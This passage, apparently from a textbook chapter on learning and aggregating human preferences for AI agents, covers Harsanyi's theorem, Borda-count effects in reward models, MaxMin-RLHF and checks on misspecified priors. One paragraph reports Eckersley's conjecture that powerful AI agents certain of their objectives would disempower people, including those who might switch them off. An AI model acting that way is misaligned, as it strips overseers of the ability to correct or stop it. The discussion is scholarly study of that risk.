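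Pranav M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions. Compared with the model before training, the trained assistant produced images that matched a reference picture significantly better, with significantly fewer questions and less total time. This is stronger evidence than results from simulated users, since real people wrote the requests and decided when to stop answering. But these people could check their answers against the reference picture, whereas a patient choosing between treatments has no such reference and may be working out her preferences as she answers.

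## Making one decision for people who want different things

Good questions are useful to an agent that can treat each person according to her answers, but a small hospital may not be able to do that. Suppose it can equip itself for only one of the three treatments from the earlier examples, so every patient with the illness will receive that one. Seventy per cent of its patients mostly want comfort, and 30 per cent mostly want a longer life. These percentages earlier described an agent's uncertainty about one patient, which her answers could reduce, but now they describe a disagreement among patients that remains however well the hospital knows each of them.

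The table gives each treatment's utility at the mean weight of each type. A treatment's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is the share of comparisons in which patients would choose it over another treatment if they made no mistakes.

| | Mostly comfort (70%) | Mostly longer life (30%) | Average | Worst-off type | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 30% |
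| Gentle | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 70% |
| Moderate | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 50% |
| Each patient's favourite | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.70 | |

The moderate treatment has the highest average utility and also leaves the worst-off type with the most utility. The gentle treatment wins the Borda count because 70 per cent of patients prefer it to either alternative. The count doesn't include the size of these preferences. Compared with the moderate treatment, the gentle one gives the majority 0.12 more utility and the minority 0.38 less.

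If the hospital could give every patient her favourite treatment, the average would rise to 0.73. Learning each patient's type is therefore worth 0.15 per patient, but only if the hospital can tailor its treatments. In that case the population distribution is only a prior, and each patient's answers soon replace it. If the hospital must give everyone the same treatment, its decision depends on the population distribution, and more data help only by making the estimated shares more accurate. The moderate treatment has the highest average as long as between 44 and 76 per cent of patients mostly want comfort. If the estimate of 70 per cent came from 51 patients, its standard error would be 6 percentage points, and the gentle treatment might still be the better choice. With 1,000 patients, the standard error would fall to 1.4 points.

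The gentle treatment's average of 0.55 also means something different in each case. A single patient of unknown type has a 70 per cent chance of a good match and a 30 per cent risk of a poor one. In the hospital, the same 30 per cent of patients always get the poor match, with no chance of a good one to make up for it. Averaging across people therefore needs a separate justification from averaging over uncertainty about one person.

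### Harsanyi's argument for averaging

The best-known defence is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955, twelve years before his work on games with unknown payoffs. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it for a fixed group of people and three conditions:

1. Each person's ranking of gambles satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
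2. The overall ranking, which says which gambles are better for the group, satisfies them too.
3. If everyone ranks gamble A at least as high as B, then A is at least as good overall. If someone also ranks A higher, then A is better overall.

If all three hold, the overall ranking follows a weighted sum of the individual utilities, with positive weights:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

By the third condition, two gambles that give everyone the same expected utilities are equally good overall, so W depends only on the list of those utilities. Tossing a fair coin to choose between two gambles averages their lists and, by the second condition, their overall values. W therefore has to be a linear function of the utilities, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

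Other rules go wrong when, for example, the moderate treatment scores only 0.48 for everyone and the hospital could instead draw lots between installing the gentle treatment and the aggressive one. The draw gives both types an expected utility of 0.50, so every patient prefers it to the moderate treatment. One way to favour the worst-off type is to score each result by its lowest utility and average the scores. The two possible results of the draw score 0.20 and 0.30, so the draw scores 0.25 and the hospital installs the moderate treatment against everyone's wishes. The other way is to compare the lowest expected utility of any type, which is 0.50 for the draw. The hospital then draws lots, but it ranks the draw above both of its possible results, which violates the independence axiom.

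A forum post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies this to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for an AI that acts on humanity's idealised wishes. It warns that an AI that doesn't add up normalised utilities may make choices that are bad for every member of the population. The warning is right for an AI that itself satisfies the axioms, but an AI that follows the second rule avoids the problem in this example by giving up the independence axiom.

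The theorem doesn't specify the weights. They depend on how the analyst puts different people's utilities on one scale, which the patients' own preferences can't determine. In the hospital, the moderate treatment has the highest weighted total if a unit of utility for patients who want a longer life counts for between 0.74 and 2.97 times as much as a unit for the others. Outside that range, one of the other two treatments has the highest total.

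*Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) recounts another argument, which Harsanyi had already sketched briefly in 1953. An impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being any member of society, and chooses as a rational person would. In the hospital, this observer has a 70 per cent chance of being someone who mostly wants comfort. The observer is in the same position as an agent treating one patient of unknown type, and arrives at the same average. The philosopher John Rawls thought that people behind such a veil of ignorance would instead choose what is best for whoever is worst off. If the moderate treatment scored 0.50 for everyone, Harsanyi's observer would choose the gentle one, which averages 0.55, and Rawls's would choose the moderate one.

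### Objections to the theorem

One group of objections concerns fairness. Bradley and Stefánsson discuss two patients with an equal claim to one kidney, a kind of case that Peter Diamond used against Harsanyi in 1967. Giving the kidney to either patient produces the same total utility, so under Harsanyi's theorem a lottery between them can't be better than picking one. Many people think the lottery is better, because the loser had a fair chance. A defender of the theorem can describe the outcomes in more detail, so that losing a fair lottery differs from losing without one. The axioms then hold again, but the utilities must include the value of fair treatment.

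Equality raises a similar problem for the third condition. Suppose that under one arrangement a coin flip decides whether two patients both recover or both die, and under another it decides which one of them recovers. Each patient has an even chance of recovering either way, so the arrangements are equally good under the condition, but someone who values equality for its own sake will prefer the first.

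People also disagree about facts. Broome (1990) explains in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* that when people use their own probabilities, the conditions can hold together only if everyone assigns the same probability to every event. For example, suppose a hospital has two equally large groups of patients, one wanting pain relief and the other longer life, and a new drug will provide one or the other. The group that gets the effect it wants gains 1, and the other loses 2. If each group is 90 per cent sure that the drug will do what it wants, each expects a gain of 0.7. The third condition then requires the hospital to adopt the drug, although the two groups' total is certain to fall by 1.

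The usual way to avoid this problem is to apply the third condition only to final outcomes. The hospital then gets utilities from its patients and probabilities from its medical records. Broome raises the strong objection that nothing is ever a final outcome, though he doesn't consider it conclusive. Whether I want to go for a swim depends on how likely I think I am to get cramp, and how much cramp would matter depends on how likely I would then be to drown. For a decision as limited as the hospital's, a workable distinction between outcomes and beliefs is probably good enough.

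People also dispute whether the utilities summed in Harsanyi's theorem measure well-being. A patient's dislike of risk might lead her to answer a standard gamble in a way that gives a partial recovery a utility of 0.75, even though her life would go only 60 per cent as well as after a full recovery. Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that adding up such utilities doesn't give total well-being, which utilitarians want to maximise. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that Broome calls this the standard objection.

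Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning until decision theory gave it one, so there was no separate quantity for Harsanyi to get wrong. On this view the dispute is about words. But an analyst still has to choose which numbers to add, because the visual analogue scale and the standard gamble give different results for the same people.

### The voting rule inside preference learning

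Developers often collect comparisons from many annotators, discard the record of who made which choice, and fit a single reward function with the logit rule. This also combines people's interests, although the developers may not have chosen a rule for combining them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted rewards rank the options by Borda count when every pair of options is equally likely to be compared.

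The proof relies on the fact that fitting adjusts the rewards until each option's predicted win rate, averaged over its comparisons, matches its actual one. Raising an option's reward raises its predicted win rate, so the option with the most wins must end up with the highest reward. When the answers about the three treatments are error-free, the fitted rewards are about 0.6 for gentle, 0 for moderate and −0.6 for aggressive, however much data the hospital collects.

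Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from poor families. Suppose that including the information raises utility by 10 for a fifth of the users and lowers it by 1 for the rest. Average utility rises by 1.2, but 80 per cent of the comparisons favour leaving the information out, so the chatbot learns to omit it.

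The Borda count also depends on things that should be irrelevant. If the hospital adds two slightly worse versions of the moderate treatment to its questionnaire, the moderate treatment wins 75 per cent of its comparisons and overtakes the gentle one, which stays at 70 per cent, even though nobody's opinion of the original treatments has changed. The rate of mistakes can also alter the result. If patients follow the logit rule with β = 20, the gentle treatment comes first, but with β = 5 the moderate one narrowly does. Patients make fewer mistakes when the difference in utility is large, so noisy answers contain some information about how much they care.

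People can also gain by giving false answers. Suppose 60 per cent of patients mostly want comfort. If everyone answers honestly, the gentle treatment wins 60 per cent of its comparisons and the moderate one wins 50 per cent. If the patients who want a longer life pretend to like the moderate treatment best, it wins 70 per cent and is chosen, which they prefer to getting the gentle one. The majority can reverse this by pretending to like the moderate treatment least. Averaging stated utilities has a similar weakness, since people can exaggerate.

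Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options satisfies five conditions that each seem plausible (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*). The theorem doesn't rule out adding people's utilities together, because utilities on a common scale contain more information than rankings.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even unlimited ones. The Borda ranking does match the average ranking when people's deviations from the average are independent across options and have the same distribution for each. That condition is plausible when the deviations are careless mistakes, but not when patients like one treatment because it offers what another lacks.

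### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning as a partial remedy. The model gives each option a distribution of scores instead of one score. In one version this is a Gaussian, and the probability that option a beats option b is

P(a beats b) = Φ( (μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. The spread represents disagreement and other hidden influences on the answers, so it needn't shrink as the data grow.

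They tested the idea on a data set in which some annotators were told to choose the more helpful of two chatbot answers and others the more harmless one. The models did not see which instruction an annotator had received. The test measured how often a model scored a harmful answer above a safe one for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
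|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over a list of scores, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution over a list of scores, lowest 1 per cent | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking answers by the bottom of the distribution, which penalises answers that one group of annotators strongly disliked. Learning a distribution was not enough by itself, since ranking by its mean did worse than the standard model. The mixture of instructions was also detectable from the models. In the Gaussian version, differences between answers explained 53 per cent of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 89 and 77 per cent on the separate sets.

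The method treats the scores of different options as independent, so unlike a mixture of types, it can't represent that the patients who like the gentle treatment are the same ones who dislike the aggressive one. This matters for decisions about groups. Even if the method started with the correct distribution of utilities for each treatment, it would predict that 49 per cent of patients prefer gentle to aggressive, when 70 per cent do.

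### Protecting the worst-off type

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, combined a mixture of types with Rawls's concern for the worst-off. Their method needs to know which comparisons came from the same person, but not that person's type. It has two stages:

1. Assign each person to the reward function that best explains all their choices, refit each function to the people assigned to it, and repeat. This is a version of EM that gives each person a single type instead of a probability for each.
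2. Find the type with the lowest average reward under the current language model, train the model to raise that reward, and repeat.

In tests where GPT-4 played annotators from two groups with different preferences, a single reward function became less accurate at predicting the minority's choices as the majority's share grew. It predicted 70 per cent of the second group's choices when the groups were equal in size, but 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing, when the first group was ten times as large. The clustering stage assigned every annotator to the right group after four rounds.

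The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's. The single-reward models learned from data in which the first group was ten times as large.

| Pair of groups | Worst-off objective, first / second group | Single reward, first / second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% / 60.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| 2 | 54.5% / 56.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
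| 3 | 57.8% / 55.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The second group gained 10 to 15 points each time, with no apparent loss to the first. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so one gain could be due to chance, but the same pattern in all three pairs makes that less likely. These groups' wishes also seem to have been fairly compatible. In an earlier test, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones. A review can be both, whereas no treatment gives the two kinds of patient everything they want.

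Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a model trained on a single reward function must serve some group worse than a model trained for that group alone, and that the guaranteed shortfall is larger for small groups with unusual preferences. They present this as an impossibility result for training with one reward, but any single policy must fall short for someone when people want incompatible things. For example, the moderate treatment gives the two types 0.12 and 0.22 less utility than their favourite treatments.

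The worst-off objective can also greatly reduce total utility. If only one patient in a thousand wanted a longer life, the moderate treatment would still score best under this objective, and 999 patients would each lose 0.12 so that one could gain 0.38. *MPO* (2025) also describes the method as prone to unstable training and says it takes a lot of computation, since it needs several reward models and further reinforcement learning.

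### Estimating the average from comparisons

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) raises a different objection to maximizing the utility of the worst-off. Comparisons between options show only differences in utility, so they don't set the common zero point needed to tell who is worst off. If the hospital subtracts 0.4 from every utility of the patients who mostly want comfort, the utilities still fit the data and the order of the averages stays the same, but the gentle treatment now has the highest minimum.

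They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards (plus a constant) gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons. They recommend weighting everyone equally, but acknowledge that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Their proof doesn't rule out maximizing the utility of the worst-off type when utilities have shared anchors, which fix the zero. They also assume that every type's answers are equally noisy, so a type that answers more carefully will get more weight.

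The target is therefore the average reward, but standard training can err either for or against a compromise. In one of their examples, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have 1. But medium summaries win 50.3 per cent of their comparisons with each of the others, so they have the highest Borda count, unlike the compromise in the hospital example.

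The Borda ranking can also depend on how often developers show each option. Using reward functions estimated from 1,519 Pew survey questions, Shirali and colleagues found that changing the mix of options could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. On a question about buying an electric car, the Borda count ranked a lukewarm answer first, while "not at all likely" had the highest average reward.

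To do better, developers need some information about the annotators. If they know that two comparisons came from the same person, they can estimate how much rewards vary between people and partly correct the training objective. If someone of every type judges every pair, they can recover the exact average by using only the unanimous cases. With the logit rule, the odds that a person prefers a to b are exp(β × difference in utility). Multiplying the odds of several people adds up their differences:

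P(all prefer a) / P(all prefer b) = exp(β × sum of the differences)

Suppose the hospital repeatedly asks one patient of each type to choose between gentle and moderate, with β = 5, and keeps only the pairs who agree. Gentle's utility minus moderate's is 0.12 for the first patient and −0.38 for the second, a sum of −0.26, so the pairs who agree should choose moderate about 79 per cent of the time. This correctly favours moderate, which has the higher average utility when the two types are equally common. But the patients agree only 39 per cent of the time, so the hospital discards most of its data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method that trains the policy directly on such comparisons and reliably finds the average must discard every disagreement.

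In a test with three simulated types of people, training on unanimous choices raised a language model's agreement with the average reward from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent. The test doesn't show how much data the method wastes, because the researchers redrew each set of choices until it was unanimous. They suggest that fitting a separate reward function to each type and averaging them may be more practical. This approach uses all the data, but needs enough of it to learn each type's reward function.

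### Giving more than one answer

A language model doesn't always have to make one decision for everyone. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of work up to October 2026, distinguishes three aims. Under Overton pluralism, the model presents the range of views that people hold. Under steerable pluralism, it answers from whatever perspective the user specifies. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would.

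The last aim is suitable for predicting survey results but can be a poor way to decide. If the hospital chose treatments at random, gentle for 70 per cent of patients and aggressive for 30 per cent, without asking anyone, it would exactly reproduce the proportions of its patients' first choices. Their average utility would be 0.52, less than if everyone had the gentle treatment. Giving each patient the treatment they prefer would raise the average to 0.73.

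A model can also match the whole population while being wrong about every group in it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of an equally large second group prefer option A. A model that reverses the two figures still correctly predicts that 50 per cent prefer A overall. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask researchers to say whose preferences they are trying to represent. Of the 70 works they reviewed, 29 specified both an aim and a real population clearly enough to classify. None of the 29 tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup.

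*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews the same difficulty using voting theory. An and Du treat every training objective that combines people's judgements as a voting rule, even if its designers didn't intend it as one. Their 18 open problems include how to audit these rules and how to make them robust to people who answer strategically.

### When the decision affects who exists

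Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed group of people, so the option with the highest total utility also has the highest average. If a decision changes the number of people, maximizing the total can conflict with maximizing the average. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, gives the example of a system that allocates medical resources and so affects people's life spans, quality of life and fertility. For such decisions, even perfect knowledge of everyone's utilities may not be enough to rank the options acceptably.

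Eckersley relies on impossibility theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. One of them concerns four conditions that each seem plausible. The first requires that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. Suppose a million people with a welfare of 100 are such a population. The other three conditions then lead to a contradiction:

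1. Raise the million people to 101 and add a huge number of people with a welfare of 1. Everyone already there is better off and the new lives are worth living, so this is no worse.
2. Give the same number of people a welfare of 2 each. If enough people were added in the first step, the gain in equality makes this at least as good.
3. Raise everyone to 3. This is better.

The last population is therefore better than the first. But its lives are barely worth living, so the first should be at least as good. Any complete ranking has to violate one of the four conditions.

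Eckersley proposes building uncertainty into the objective instead of picking a condition to reject. One way is to leave some comparisons undecided, which must include at least two of the four because any three determine the fourth. Another way is to assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one condition, so the four conditions' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1, and the highest must be at least 25 per cent. For a cycle of n comparisons, the highest must be at least 1/n.

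This uncertainty is about what is good overall, and interviewing people won't necessarily reduce it. The uncertainty also doesn't help an agent that just averages the possible utility functions, because the average is itself a utility function, which gives a complete ranking and so violates one of the conditions again. Eckersley recognises this and suggests other decision rules, such as taking the action most likely to be best if it leads by a set margin, and otherwise asking a human.

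The result of such a rule can depend on whether the agent compares options one step at a time or all at once. Suppose four rankings are equally probable and each violates a different condition. Every step around the cycle has a 75 per cent chance of being an improvement or at least no worse. An agent that considered each step separately would take all of them and end up where it started, while one that compared all four populations together would find each equally likely to be best and would ask for help.

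Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while agents that are uncertain of their objectives will not, unless those others threaten a wide range of the agents' possible objectives. Neither conjecture has a proof, and the exception in the second is large. For example, if a paperclip-making AI is unsure only about which colour to make, people who might switch it off threaten all of its possible objectives.

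## Checking the distribution and recognising when it is wrong

The decision rules in earlier sections assume that the distribution over utility functions is correct. If it is wrong, an agent can ask sensible questions, calculate a small expected loss and still recommend the wrong treatment. An analyst can catch many errors in the distribution by testing it on people whose answers were not used to fit it.

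### Likelihood and coverage

The most general test is the log density that the fitted distribution gives to each held-out person's answers, averaged over people. The score means little by itself, but it is useful for comparing models. The table compares two models of the seriously ill patients from earlier sections, whose stated weights on living longer contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. One model has the two types of patient, and the other is a single Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation.

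| Stated weight | Density with two types | Density with one Gaussian | Difference in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.98 | 1.27 | +0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.46 | −0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.64 | +0.29 |

The two-type model scores better than the single Gaussian if most held-out patients resemble one of its types. If more than about 40 per cent of them stated 0.5, and the rest split seven to three between 0.3 and 0.8, the single Gaussian would score better. A model can also score far better on the people it was fitted to than on new people, typically because one of its types has narrowed to fit a few individuals.

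One model can have a better likelihood score than another even when both are bad. Coverage instead tests each model against a fixed standard, since a 90 per cent interval should contain about 90 per cent of the held-out values. If it contains only 70 per cent, the agent is overconfident, and if it contains nearly all of them, the agent will ask more questions than it needs to. With 51 people, the standard error of the measured coverage is about 4 percentage points, so this test detects only large failures.

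Analysts should check intervals of several widths, and check them separately for any groups they can identify, because a single interval can look right when the distribution is wrong. If the two-type model is correct, the single Gaussian's 90 per cent interval runs from 0.04 to 0.86 and contains the true weight for 92 per cent of patients, which is close to the intended share. But its 50 per cent interval contains the true weight for only 41 per cent. The 90 per cent interval also covers almost everyone who mostly wants comfort, but only 73 per cent of those who mostly want a longer life.

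Similarly, predictions about choices are well calibrated if options given an 80 per cent chance of winning a comparison win about 80 per cent of the time. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that output uncertainty estimates, groups similar predictions and averages the gaps between predicted and actual frequencies. Suppose half the predictions are 90 per cent and come true 80 per cent of the time, while the other half are 60 per cent and come true 60 per cent of the time. The calibration error is then 5 percentage points. The framework also tests upper and lower bounds on each probability. Bounds of 0 and 100 per cent would always pass, so it separately measures how often a model makes confident predictions that are right and how often it makes confident predictions that are wrong.

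### Predicted and actual loss

A distribution with good coverage can still lead to bad decisions, because the same error may be harmless for one choice and serious for another. To test the decisions, the analyst needs people whose complete utility functions are known but weren't used to fit the distribution. The agent sees only these people's answers to the questions it asks, and the analyst compares its predicted loss with the loss under the complete function. When Chajewska and colleagues did this for prenatal testing, the predicted loss started well above the actual loss because the prior was broad, and the two converged as the agent asked more questions.

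The dangerous failure is when the actual loss exceeds the predicted loss. Suppose the agent assumes noise of 0.1 in the patients' stated weights, but the actual noise is 0.2. A patient states a weight of 0.6, and the agent recommends the aggressive treatment with a predicted loss of 0.06. Patients who state 0.6 have an average true weight of 0.53, and their average loss is 0.17.

Even this test treats the complete interview as the truth. If the interview distorts everyone's answers in the same way, both sides of the comparison contain that distortion.

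### Repeated questions

Asking a person the same question twice measures the noise in their answers. If each answer contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the differences between first and second answers should have a standard deviation of about 0.14. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.28 instead, the noise is about 0.2. The repeat should come late in the interview, since people who remember their first answer tend to give it again. Repeating a question can't reveal a mistake that someone makes both times.

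### Sensitivity to the assumptions

Some assumptions remain uncertain even after every test, so the analyst should vary them and see whether the recommendation changes. For the patient who stated 0.6, the recommendation is the aggressive treatment if her mean weight is above 0.58 and the moderate one otherwise.

| Assumptions | Mean weight after her answer | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Two types, 70% mostly want comfort, noise 0.1 | 0.60 | Aggressive |
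| Noise 0.05 instead | 0.62 | Aggressive |
| Noise 0.2 instead | 0.53 | Moderate |
| 80% mostly want comfort instead | 0.57 | Moderate |
| One Gaussian instead of two types | 0.58 | Practically a tie |

The share of patients who mostly want comfort is estimated at 70 per cent, from a sample of 51. The recommendation changes if that share is above 76 per cent, which is only one standard error higher. When a recommendation is this fragile, it is better to ask another question or leave the choice to the patient.

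The agent can also treat a setting it is unsure of, such as the noise level, as another unknown. Suppose noise levels of 0.1 and 0.2 are equally probable at first. An answer of 0.6 is unusual for both types, so it raises the probability of the higher noise level to 63 per cent. The patient's mean weight is then 0.55, and the agent recommends the moderate treatment.

Bergen and colleagues tested how sensitive their model of how people infer preferences was to two settings. When they varied β, the consistency of choices, from 0.1 to 20, the model's mean squared error against participants' judgements varied between 0.04 and 0.1. The error varied over the same range when they changed how tightly the prior clustered around its centre. They had chosen both settings to fit the same judgements, so the model's good fit partly reflects that choice.

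### When the method of asking changes the answer

The treatment recommended for a patient can depend on whether her utilities are measured with the standard gamble or the visual analogue scale. In the earlier choice between treatments X and Y, Y is better if a partial recovery has a utility above 0.571. Suppose a patient's answers give it a utility of 0.65 on the standard gamble, which favours Y, and 0.50 on the visual analogue scale, which favours X. The average, 0.575, is too close to the threshold to clearly favour either treatment.

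Irrelevant details also affect people's answers. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so no single correction would remove it. The paper also cites evidence that question order changes how people assess their own values.

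An analyst can randomise the order, use both methods with some of the people, and add a term for each method to the noise model, so that a systematic difference between the methods isn't mistaken for a difference in taste. But if gamble answers are 0.15 higher on average than scale answers, the analyst can't tell from the data whether the gamble answers are 0.15 too high or the scale answers are 0.15 too low. For a choice between risky treatments, there is more reason to trust the standard gamble, because its questions involve the same kind of risk.

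### Values that the prior rules out

If the prior gives the true utility function zero probability, no answer from the person can raise that probability. The agent usually becomes certain of the candidate that fits the answers best, rather than remaining undecided.

Suppose the agent assumes that a patient's weight on living longer is either 0.3, with probability 0.7, or 0.8, with probability 0.3, when it is actually 0.52. She makes 40 choices between the aggressive and gentle treatments, following the logit rule with β = 5, and picks the aggressive one 22 times. The agent is now more than 99.9 per cent sure that her weight is 0.3, so it no longer has a reason to let her decide. It favours 0.3 even though she chose the aggressive treatment more often, because under the logit rule 18 gentle choices are less likely at a weight of 0.8 than 22 aggressive choices are at 0.3.

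Comparing the most probable candidate's predictions with the data shows the problem. A patient with a weight of 0.3 would pick the aggressive treatment about 5 times in 40, not the 22 times observed. The posterior gives only the relative probabilities of the candidates, so it can't show that all of them fit badly.

A simple safeguard is to reserve a little prior probability for possibilities the model would otherwise rule out. If the agent had given a prior probability of 0.001 to a uniform spread of weights from 0 to 1, the 40 choices would have moved almost all of the posterior probability to that spread, and the posterior mean would have been close to 0.52. Hard bounds, error-free response models and too few types can all accidentally give a possibility zero probability, and a broad background component protects against most of these mistakes. It can't help if the patient cares about something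 that isn't in the model, such as being treated near her family.

### A wrong response model

When the response model is wrong, more data make the agent more confident in the wrong values. Suppose doctors present the aggressive treatment as the standard one, and patients tend to accept whatever is standard. Suppose also that, for a patient with a weight of 0.3 and β = 5, this adds 0.8 to the treatment's apparent advantage. She now chooses it 88 per cent of the time instead of 12 per cent. An agent that ignores how the treatment was presented infers a weight of about 0.7, and becomes more confident in that estimate as it observes more choices.

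Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, analyse how large such errors can become when people act over time. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies identically, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. If the observer is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts the future, or about what each action leads to, the inferred reward can be 0.5 away from the true one.

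When an action's gains and losses nearly cancel, a small error in the assumed discount factor can lead an observer to the wrong conclusion about a person's preferences. Suppose an operation reduces a patient's comfort by 10 units this year and increases it by 11 next year. With her discount factor of 0.92, the operation is worth 0.92 × 11 − 10 = 0.12, so she accepts. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.90 calculates −0.1 and concludes that she must like something about the operation itself. The error of 0.02 in the discount factor lowers the calculated value by only 0.22, but that is enough to make it negative.

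Skalse and Abate also prove that, under the logit rule, almost identical behaviour can come from very different reward functions. Their measure of the difference between reward functions ignores how strongly people care, so some of these differences matter little in practice. For example, someone who barely prefers the aggressive treatment and someone who barely prefers the gentle one have opposite rankings, but both choose almost at random and neither loses much from a wrong recommendation.

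These are worst cases over all possible reward functions. A prior that makes near-cancellations improbable would reduce the danger, provided it didn't exclude the true reward function. An incorrect β is harmless in this analysis, as Skalse and Abate (2022) had shown in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, because it changes only the scale of one person's rewards. It may not be harmless when averaging over people or candidate functions, because the scale matters there. Skalse and Abate recommend checking learned reward functions carefully and combining behaviour with other kinds of data.

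### Values and errors in reasoning

An experiment can measure how much the doctor's presentation matters. If doctors present the gentle treatment as standard half the time, the patient with a weight of 0.3 chooses the aggressive treatment 0.2 per cent of the time when they do and 88 per cent of the time when they don't. We can infer the effect of 0.8 from this gap, but not whether she follows the presentation by mistake or because she wants to do what her doctor considers normal.

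Armstrong and Mindermann show that this difficulty is completely general. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's errors. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly that behaviour.

| What the person wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Whatever she chooses | Takes the option with the highest reward |
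| The opposite of what she chooses | Takes the option with the lowest reward |
| Nothing | Follows fixed habits |

All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so observing her in new ones can't separate them. Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the prior. In the logit rule, for example, changing the signs of both β and the utilities leaves every choice probability unchanged. Analysts exclude the reversed explanation by requiring β to be positive.

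Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward function together. Given a program for the person's behaviour, each explanation in the table needs only a few extra instructions, and reversing a sensible explanation adds little more than two minus signs. Both results are proved for any reasonable programming language. A sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones because it must also include the size of each of the person's biases, though this is a conjecture supported by argument. Taking running time into account doesn't change the conclusion.

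The observer therefore needs what they call normative assumptions, which say something about what counts as a good choice and can't come from observation. The assumptions in use differ greatly in strength:

- People choose better options more often than worse ones, with random errors. This fixes the direction of their preferences, but it treats every systematic error as a preference.
- People choose well in certain situations, such as simple choices with full information. An analyst can learn their values there and measure their errors elsewhere. This is weaker, but someone has to pick the situations.
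- People's planners resemble the logit rule, and the analyst can learn the departures from cases where the rewards are already known. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early attempt along these lines promising.
- The analyst knows what the parts of the person's reasoning represent.

Their poker example illustrates the last of these. Alice has a strong hand, Bob has been playing confidently, and she calls instead of folding. She may want money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. An observer could distinguish these explanations by looking at how she decides. In the first, she estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are high. In the second, she estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls if they are low. But the observer would still need to know which part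 of her brain represents the cards.

Under the theorem, values cannot be learned from behaviour alone, but many of the extra assumptions needed are uncontroversial. Nobody seriously suspects that patients who refuse a deadly gamble want to die and always choose wrongly. Habits, defaults and attitudes to risk are harder, because thoughtful people disagree about what counts as an error. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their minds about the rational answer to the Allais paradox after hearing an argument.

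### Preferences that change or form during the interview

A fixed distribution describes what people wanted when someone asked them, but their preferences may have changed by the time the agent acts. Chajewska and colleagues suggested assigning a probability to such changes, though they considered this philosophically controversial.

The simplest model lets each weight drift at random. Suppose a weight drifts by about 0.1 a year and a stated value has noise of 0.1, both measured as standard deviations. As evidence about the current weight, an answer from today has a variance of 0.01 and an answer from four years ago has a variance of 0.01 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.05, so the older answer should count one-fifth as much. Repeated questions can separate drift from noise, because noise makes answers differ even within an hour, while drift makes the differences grow with the time between them.

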